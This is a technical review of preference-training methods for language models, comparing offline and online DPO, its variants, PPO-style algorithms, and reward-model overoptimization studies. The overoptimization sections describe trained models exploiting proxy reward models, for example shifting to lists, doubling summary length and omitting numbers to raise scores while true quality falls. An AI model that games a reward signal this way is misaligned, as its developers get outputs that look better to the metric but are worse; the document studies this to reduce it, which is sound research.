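Offline training still barely improved on the SFT model when both answers in each pair came from a finished online model with a very high win rate. Pairs that included an answer from the SFT model itself worked better. The offline runs also made the preferred answers in the dataset less probable, and lowered the loss by reducing the probability of the rejected answers even more. These results fit poorly with the common view that DPO works by imitating good answers and avoiding bad ones.

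These were small models, mostly of 770 million parameters, and a simulated judge scored them. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with DPO itself on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A copy of the model writes the answers and receives the latest weights every $s$ training steps, so training with $s = 1$ is fully online. Offline training never updates the copy, so every answer comes from the starting model. In every case, a reward model labels the chat answers and a program checks the math answers, so the DPO runs differ mainly in how often the copy is updated.

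| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Math500 is a set of math problems, and the other two benchmarks test general chat. Offline DPO improves on the starting model on every benchmark but is well behind the other methods. Training on slightly out-of-date answers keeps most of the benefit of online training. On math, updating the copy only every 100 steps gave 58.9, as good as updating it at every step. This matters because writing answers is slow, and semi-online training allows many machines to write them in parallel. On chat, updating every 10 steps was about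 as good as online training by three of these measures but seven points worse on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge.

The last two rows come closest to comparing the losses alone, because online DPO and GRPO both use answers generated during training and the same source of rewards. The two methods tie on math, online DPO leads on AlpacaEval, and the winner on Arena-Hard depends on the judge. GRPO is a simplified relative of PPO, so this isn't quite the comparison people had in mind in 2023. Still, it is the best support for the idea that DPO's loss can substitute for reinforcement learning, although that support holds only when DPO is trained without the fixed dataset that made it convenient.

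### When stored answers are good enough

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, argue that the advantage of fresh answers depends on how likely the reference model already is to write good answers. Four of the DPO paper's six authors also worked on this one.

Tajwar and colleagues tested the effect of fresh sampling with artificial rewards based only on length. In one task, the best answer was the shortest possible, which the reference model rarely wrote. PPO learned faster and reached a higher reward when it trained on fresher answers. In another, the best answer had the average length of answers in the dataset. The reference model already wrote answers close to that length, and freshness made almost no difference. When the researchers skewed the comparisons so that they overlapped less with the reference model's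 own answers, the benefit of fresh sampling grew.

They expect real preference data to resemble the first task, because labelers tend to favor answers much longer than the reference model usually writes. Fresher answers helped in a test on general instructions with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a simulated judge, but the test used two other online algorithms and did not compare PPO with DPO.

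The argument also implies that DPO should be very sensitive to its starting model, and two studies support this. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset of safety comparisons. DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions. When they first fine-tuned that model on safe answers from the same dataset, the figure rose to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% even from the general model. Iterative DPO eventually reached 99.9%, though its answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

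Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, found a larger effect with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model. Their DPO pairs consisted of an answer by GPT-5.1, which they treated as the expert, and a stored answer from the model in training. An AI judge then compared each trained model with the original one:

| Method | From the original model | From a model first fine-tuned on the expert answers |
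|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on a direct score | 72.4% | 73.8% |

DPO loses by 25 points in the first column and wins by 8 in the second. Running only one of these experiments would have led to a confident but misleading conclusion. The expert answers were presumably very different from what the original model would write, and training the model to imitate them first made them more familiar to it.

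Imitation alone had already reached 79.0%, and its margin of error overlaps with that of DPO's 82.0%, so DPO may have added very little. DPO also trained on the expert answers, while reinforcement learning used only another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table is therefore better evidence about DPO's starting point than about which algorithm is stronger.

### Does the gap close in larger models?

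Tang and colleagues found that the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as they scaled the model from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The most recent figures show the gap narrowing faster, though on a rather different task. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to read two to five programs and pick the correct one without running any of them. The labels came from running the programs, so the reward depended on whether the model picked correctly and not on human taste.

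GRPO picked the right program more often than DPO, by 23.27 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.65 points at 14 billion. At the larger size, DPO used about a fifth as much compute per training step, even counting the compute needed to build its dataset. On the test set with the most similar programs, DPO did as well as GRPO (67.6% against 66.8%).

Formatting partly explains the gap at the small size. The grading software could read only 43% of the 1.5B DPO model's answers, and it counted the rest as wrong. The model's overall accuracy was about 21%, so roughly half of its readable answers were correct, compared with 44% of all GRPO's answers. The readable answers may have been to easier problems, so this doesn't show that the two models were equally good judges. But much of the gap's decline from 23 points to 7 may reflect larger models learning to finish their answers properly,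 rather than stored data becoming more useful.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained GRPO on slightly old answers by sampling a large batch and then making several updates from it. At 14 billion parameters, this version averaged 75.3%, barely better than offline DPO, while GRPO with fresh answers averaged 80.5%. They say this contradicts Lanchantin and colleagues, and they suggest the cause is their own use of models that reason at length before answering, along with an improved version of GRPO. A simpler possible explanation is that the two studies ran different tests, since Lanchantin and colleagues used old answers only with the DPO loss and kept GRPO fully online. The DPO loss may tolerate old answers better than GRPO does. If so, the choice of loss matters most in semi-online training, where developers reuse answers to save money, but none of these studies has compared the two losses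 there on the same task.

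## Large sweeps over many algorithms and DPO variants

Most DPO variants come from papers that introduce a new loss and compare it with older ones. These comparisons tend to favor the new loss, because researchers tune it but often leave the older method on its default settings. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) criticizes this practice. Sweeps, which train many methods over a grid of settings, are usually a fairer test. In most sweeps, the better variants roughly tie with DPO, and larger gaps tend to come from something other than the idea behind the loss, such as a badly chosen setting.

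### What the variants change

IPO gives training a place to stop, which the DPO loss lacks. Azar and colleagues worried that DPO could therefore push a model toward giving one answer with certainty, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains. Their loss has a target instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

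At a beta of 0.1, the target gap is 5. Training reaches it when the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one are about 148 ($e^5$) times what they were in the reference model. A larger gap raises the loss again.

KTO does not need preference pairs, and *KTO* (2024) reports that it matches or outperforms methods that do. ORPO drops the reference model and combines SFT and preference training in one stage. *ORPO* (2024) reports that the method's win rate against DPO grew with model size.

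Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, made the boldest claim. Their loss scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model, and asks the preferred answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The idea is to train on roughly the quantity that governs what the model writes. DPO doesn't do this. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, and it cut training time by about 20%.

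The same experiments were much less kind to the other variants. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjust for the judge's taste for long answers:

| Loss | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
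| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

IPO, KTO and ORPO trail DPO in every column, although Meng and colleagues tuned all of them. (Results on Arena-Hard were more mixed.) DPO was also a rival to SimPO, so Meng and colleagues had no obvious reason to favor it over the other three. Most of SimPO's gain seems to depend on averaging over tokens. Without that step, SimPO's score in the first column fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, well below DPO's.

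### PPO against simpler algorithms

Other researchers kept reinforcement learning and simplified PPO. PPO treats each token as a separate decision and trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a half-written answer. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that this machinery protects against overly large updates, which are a danger for a model that starts from scratch but much less of one for a fine-tuned language model, which already puts most of its probability on a few sensible next tokens. In the paper's experiments, PPO's limit on update size took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

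Their alternative is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, which treats the whole answer as one decision. It makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, such as the average of past rewards. A version called RLOO samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one, which makes it a close relative of GRPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers with human-written summaries, or with the preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue data:

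| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

PPO's 32.0% looks like the result of a failed run. Its answers in that test averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, so the 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO is not a good comparison of the two algorithms. The three-point gap between REINFORCE and PPO on summaries is more believable. The case against DPO is also weaker than the top row suggests, because plain REINFORCE lost to DPO in both dialogue tests, and beating DPO there required sampling several new answers per prompt.

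Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, retested this argument on a much larger scale, with about 17 algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on summarization and on Anthropic's dialogue data, and searched over three values for each of three settings per algorithm. The best results came from GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, DPO, IPO and best-of-n cloning, which trains the model to imitate the best of n sampled answers. PPO did not make the top group. These results support the argument's claim about PPO but show no clear advantage for REINFORCE over DPO.

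The order within the top group means very little. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model judged each trained model against the SFT model on 200 prompts, and it was right only about 70% of the time. If it errs equally often in each direction, true win rates of 70% and 60% would be measured as 58% and 54%, each with a margin of error of about 7 points.

This sweep's results are compatible with the studies in which PPO wins, mainly because Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online. They collected new comparisons during training, so their DPO did not have the disadvantage of relying on stored answers.

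The sweep also tuned PPO only modestly. It varied the learning rate, the KL penalty weight and one other setting, but not the batch size, which mattered a great deal when Xu and colleagues tuned PPO. Neither task involved code, where PPO's lead over DPO has been largest. The sweep is a reasonable guide for someone with a small model and little time for tuning, but it doesn't show that well-tuned PPO loses to DPO on a fixed dataset.

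### Twenty losses on school math

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran the largest test devoted to DPO variants. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, five runs each, changing only the loss. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, and Li measured accuracy on new GSM8K problems. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants scored higher and eight lower, but none was significantly better than DPO.

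If all 19 variants were exactly as good as DPO, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag any given variant as significant 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in 19 independent tests is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or about 62%. (These tests share the same DPO runs, so the true figure is somewhat lower.) Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.0026 and keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, which is significant at the usual 5% level but not after the correction.

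Such a strict test makes real improvements hard to find. DPO's five scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much scatter and five runs per method, a variant would need to lead by about six points to pass. Li estimates that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, which is far too optimistic. A ten-point gain is unlikely for any of these variants at these settings, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of three or four points.

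The only significant difference was that SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO. This probably has more to do with SimPO's settings than its design. Li writes that the variants ran with their published defaults, but the paper lists a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta between 2.0 and 2.5.

The mismatch matters because SimPO's formula gives the preferred answer even odds of winning only when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by $\gamma/\beta$. At Li's settings this margin is 5, so the preferred answer's tokens must be about 148 times as probable, on a geometric average, as the rejected answer's. IPO at the same beta targets a factor of 148 over the whole answer. Meng and colleagues' settings require a factor of only 1.1 to 2.2 per token. Li's SimPO runs therefore kept making strong updates on pairs that the model could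 already tell apart.

But SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters with the same settings, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%, so bad settings can't be the whole explanation. Li presents this as a reversal caused by scale, but the claim rests on very little data, because a bug made runs with different random seeds identical and Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing it. The ranking also depends on how the software extracts answers. The 85.8% counts only answers in the expected format. Under a more flexible rule, DPO leads with 85.0% and SimPO drops to fourth of five methods with 81.0%.

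None of this work used human preferences, and the differences between methods barely extended beyond the training task. In Li's main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, but the same models scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder set of problems.

### The same search for every method

Tuning every method separately takes a lot of compute, so few sweeps do it thoroughly. Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 86,000 GPU hours on just three losses: DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their own version of DPO that divides each answer's score by its length. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one set of safety and helpfulness comparisons, tested it on prompts from another, and used a reward model to judge the answers.

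The three methods scored about the same at their best settings. SimPO's best model beat DPO's in 51.1% of direct comparisons and lost 47.5%, but SimPO had more chances in the search, with 24 combinations of beta and margin against five values of beta for DPO. DPO's scores dropped faster away from its best settings, and many of its runs barely improved on the SFT model. SimPO's best model also wrote answers about 23% shorter than DPO's. A developer who can do only a few runs may therefore do better with a length-normalized loss, even though its best result is no better.

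In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each of eight losses, which they sorted into two groups. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Pointwise losses separately push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down.

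With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. The split was the same with Mistral 7B. DPO scored lowest of the pairwise losses on Llama, 2.5 points below SimPO, but the margins of error were about two points either way, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference. On an easier task, summarizing Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%.

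Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which doesn't help rank the answers. This would hurt results only on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks, and neither pointwise nor pairwise losses work well on very hard ones. They support this explanation with small controlled experiments and limit their conclusion to training on stored pairs.

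Their results undercut ORPO's main selling point, that it needs no separate SFT stage. In its original one-stage form, ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When they ran SFT first, as with DPO, and used only the preference part of ORPO's loss, the win rate rose to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%.

### Where a variant may help

Newer papers on particular applications still find no general winner. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), IPO, KTO, ORPO and another variant, CPO, did not consistently beat DPO at writing Amazon reviews in a given user's style. But there are signs that the methods do differ on tasks with exact answers. There, a good answer and a bad one may differ by a single token, as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5" do, and training that makes the bad answer less likely can make the good one less likely too.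 ORPO in its original form counters this by continuing to train the model to imitate the preferred answer. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was in the reference model.

These two losses had the highest averages in Li's sweep. ORPO also kept more math ability than DPO in three of the four setups that Meng and colleagues tested, by 11 to 20 points on GSM8K, although they trained on general chat data. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) trains models to extract structured information from what patients write. In that paper, DPO-Positive scored 72.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 70.2% for DPO and 54.5% for IPO, while SimPO failed to converge.

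But SFT alone had reached about 77% on that task, and only the paper's new variant did better, at 81.4%. SFT also scored slightly higher than ORPO in Li's experiments, 54.4% to 53.9%. On such tasks, these losses may beat DPO mostly because they undo less of what the model learned from SFT.

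## Simulations with a known reward: the overoptimization curves

The training comparisons so far relied on a judge's verdicts or benchmark scores, neither of which measures an answer's true quality. Gao and colleagues ran a simulation that defined true quality as the score from a large reward model, InstructGPT's own 6-billion-parameter one. They could follow this score, the gold reward, through a whole optimization run and see where it began to fall.

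### The 2022 experiment

An SFT model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT-style prompts, and the answer with the higher gold reward was always labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized against the proxies with best-of-n and, separately, with PPO.

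The proxy and gold rewards both rise at first, but the gold reward later levels off and falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, it scored one about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, so the published curves average over many prompts.

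Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the SFT model. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they used its square root, $d$. These two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the SFT model. Alpha sets how fast the gain grows at first, and beta sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. (This beta is unrelated to the one in the DPO loss.) Both constants depend on the proxy, and Gao and colleagues estimated them separately for the two methods.

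For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or strictly at most that, where $n$ is the number of samples. If alpha is 1 and beta is 0.25, the gain $d - 0.25d^2$ is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$. The KL divergence there is $d^2 = 4$, which takes about 147 samples to reach.

| Samples ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
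| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, best-of-n achieves 83% of its largest possible gain with ten samples, and the gain declines slowly after the peak. Losing all of it would take a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples per prompt. Few users would therefore notice a problem.

Reinforcement learning moves much further from the SFT model, and its peak is harder to locate. The second formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which is a KL divergence of about 400 with the same constants. If beta were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the best-of-n peak would move from a KL divergence of 4 to 6.25, but the reinforcement learning peak would move from about 400 to about 3,000. A small error in the constants therefore makes the formula nearly useless for deciding when to stop training, even if its form is right.

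Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The researchers chose it because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, and it can't hold for very small amounts of training because its slope at zero is infinite.

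### What changed the curves, and why they turn down

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. Beta fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and for reinforcement learning a single alpha fitted proxies of every size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold reward from the proxy's size. More comparisons also helped, although alpha and beta varied less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons clearly helped, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once gave no improvement.

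Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes tested. The larger model started from a higher gold reward and gained less.

The most surprising result concerned the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent overoptimization. At a given KL divergence, training with the penalty reached a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. The penalty only kept the model from drifting past a certain point, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues therefore set it to zero in all their other runs, so most of their PPO curves describe training without a standard part of RLHF.

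They also worked out which kinds of error could make the gold reward fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and that both follow bell curves. An answer whose proxy score is one point above average then has an expected gold score that is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points above average. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, half of every apparent gain is real. That is disappointing, but the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does. For it to fall, the proxy has to be wrong in a systematic way about text unlike its training data.

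### The rise and fall in other models and methods

Later experiments have mostly reproduced the shape of the curves. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Under PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell, as it had in 2022. Under best-of-n with clean labels, they struggled to see a decline even with 12,500 samples per prompt, which took about 700 GPU hours. The decline became clear when they randomly flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

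*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same curve for PPO with a third model family, Meta's OPT. The curve is now standard teaching, and Lambert presents it in lecture slides as the recurring pattern of RLHF runs, in which the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline.

It was less obvious that DPO would behave this way, because it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a different loss), each with seven strengths of the KL constraint. Instead of using a gold reward, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

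Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. With a loose constraint, they peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so the usual advice to train for one full pass would already have been too much. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got worse almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, held up better and showed little or no decline with IPO, which fits the purpose of IPO's target gap.

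The decline under DPO probably has a different cause from the one in RLHF. PPO steers the model toward answers that the reward model scores too highly, whereas DPO can shift probability to bad answers that are absent from its training data. Length is the best-known thing that preference-trained models overdo, but correcting for it did not remove the decline.

### Do the formulas hold?

Showing that a curve rises and then falls establishes much less than showing that it follows a particular formula. Rafailov and colleagues tested the formula by fitting the reinforcement learning version to their DPO-type models, with win rates in place of gold rewards. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form that Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. We therefore can't use these data to choose between the two 2022 formulas,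 and many other humped curves would presumably have fitted too. Rafailov and colleagues also estimated new constants on a different scale, so their test provides no evidence about the original ones.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the gain depends on the number of comparisons, which the 2022 paper had not fully worked out. They derived a law before fitting it. Suppose that the gold rewards of the possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. When $n$ is large, the best of $n$ random answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of about $\log n$. The gain at a KL divergence of $K$ is therefore at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with a perfect reward model.

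The data set a similar limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and in this simplified setting they carry no information about any others. At best, then, one can pick the best of $2M$ answers. Combining the two limits gives

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are suitable for a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of this order. Leaving out the constants, the gain grows as the square root of $\log M$ or of $K$, whichever is smaller.

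This explains why the 2022 curves start out roughly as straight lines in $d$. It also implies that the KL divergence should grow only as fast as $\log M$, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies increasing it by about 0.7. The formula bounds what the best choice could achieve with the available data, so it does not describe the decline when a developer optimizes past that point.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward that each could reach. With clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak. With labels drawn at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, it explained about 95% or 96%.

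These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because each fit has two adjustable constants and ten data points, and any slowly flattening curve will fit well under those conditions. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation with clean labels, against 99.2% for $\sqrt{\log M}$, and it was slightly ahead with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ did significantly better when labels were clean. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted badly everywhere. The experiments therefore strongly support very slow growth, but support the exact form less strongly. They don't test the law's other half, the dependence on KL divergence, in the same way. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt, rather than training a language model.

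The slow growth matters in practice, whichever form is right. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

### Averaging several reward models

If each proxy makes different mistakes, an answer overrated by one should not be overrated by the others. Coste and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They tried the average of the five scores, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for how much the scores differed.

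With best-of-n, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimization. Their final gold reward was about 30% higher than a single proxy's with clean labels, and up to 75% higher with a quarter of the labels flipped. Under noisy labels, the gold reward still declined when the proxies were simply averaged, because one badly mistaken proxy can raise the average. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and its gold reward then stayed well below that of the ensembles. This agrees with the 2022 finding that a penalty alone works like early stopping, and shows that the penalty can be more useful alongside a better reward signal.

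Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were much less optimistic. They used human preference data instead of labels from a gold model, and trained 25 reward models per task and size, from five separately pretrained language models. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. For the best of 64 summaries, the win rate over the SFT model was 90.0% with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared one pretraining run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, however, quality could still fall while the training reward rose. Ensembles made this less common but did not prevent it.

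They also found out what the models were exploiting. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list form. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, the share rose to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Models trained to be factually accurate wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so neither averaging their scores nor penalizing disagreement could expose the problem.

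The difference between the two papers probably comes from their data. Coste and colleagues' labels came from the gold model itself, apart from random flips, so their proxies' mistakes were largely random, and an ensemble is good at removing random mistakes. Human comparisons contain regular patterns that are only loosely related to quality, and every reward model trained on them can pick up the same ones. The claim that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization therefore applies to a simulation in which shared errors, the hardest for an ensemble to remove, were rare.

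### Collecting new comparisons between rounds

Developers often repeat the whole procedure. They collect comparisons of the latest model's answers, train a new reward model and optimize again, so that the reward model keeps up with the text it has to score. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, and alpha and beta stay the same, the final gold reward is higher than after a single round by

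$$\beta\, d \log k$$

The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$, so each further round is worth less.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, small proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The results broadly agree with the prediction. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but gains faded after the third round for most methods, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method tested. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones.

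The assumptions behind the prediction held up less well. Beta presumably changed as reward models became more robust over the rounds, although the formula treats it as constant. The formula also assumes that each round continues where the previous one ended. Wolf and colleagues found that models trained this way often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even as the reward model improved. They found that restarting every round from the SFT model was safer but less flexible.

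### Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it picks the preferred answer in comparisons it was not trained on. The 2022 results seem to justify this, since larger proxies and more data improved both accuracy and the final gold reward. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of how they reached that error, but found only weak evidence for this.

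Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing among reward models with similar scores. In one of Coste and colleagues' ensembles, the proxy with the highest error on held-out data was the one that avoided overoptimization, while others with lower error did not. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models differed by less than a point or so in accuracy on each task, yet two of them from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among DPO-trained models of the same size, the accuracy of a model's implicit reward had almost no relation to the quality of its summaries.

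Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model tends to write. Suppose three answers, from worst to best, score 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. The ranking is perfect, but basic reinforcement learning adjusts each answer's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the average, and these distances are tiny. A reward model that scores the same answers 0, 2 and 1 gets the top two in the wrong order, but it quickly teaches the language model to avoid the worst one. This should be less of a problem for algorithms that rescale the scores for each prompt, such as GRPO.

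Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, predict best-of-n results well but PPO results less reliably. With PPO, it also helps if the reward model and the language model come from the same base model.

The most direct test so far is in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). The paper used online DPO to train language models to write stories, with AI judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters choosing the better of two newly generated stories. Some judges reasoned before they answered, and others gave only a verdict. The gold preferences came from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes.

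At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges trained the better language model, as rated by the gold judge. The gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty from the match results in five of the eight. Similarly, a reasoning judge saved when it was 79.2% accurate trained a better story writer than the same judge saved later in the same training run, when it was 82.3% accurate.

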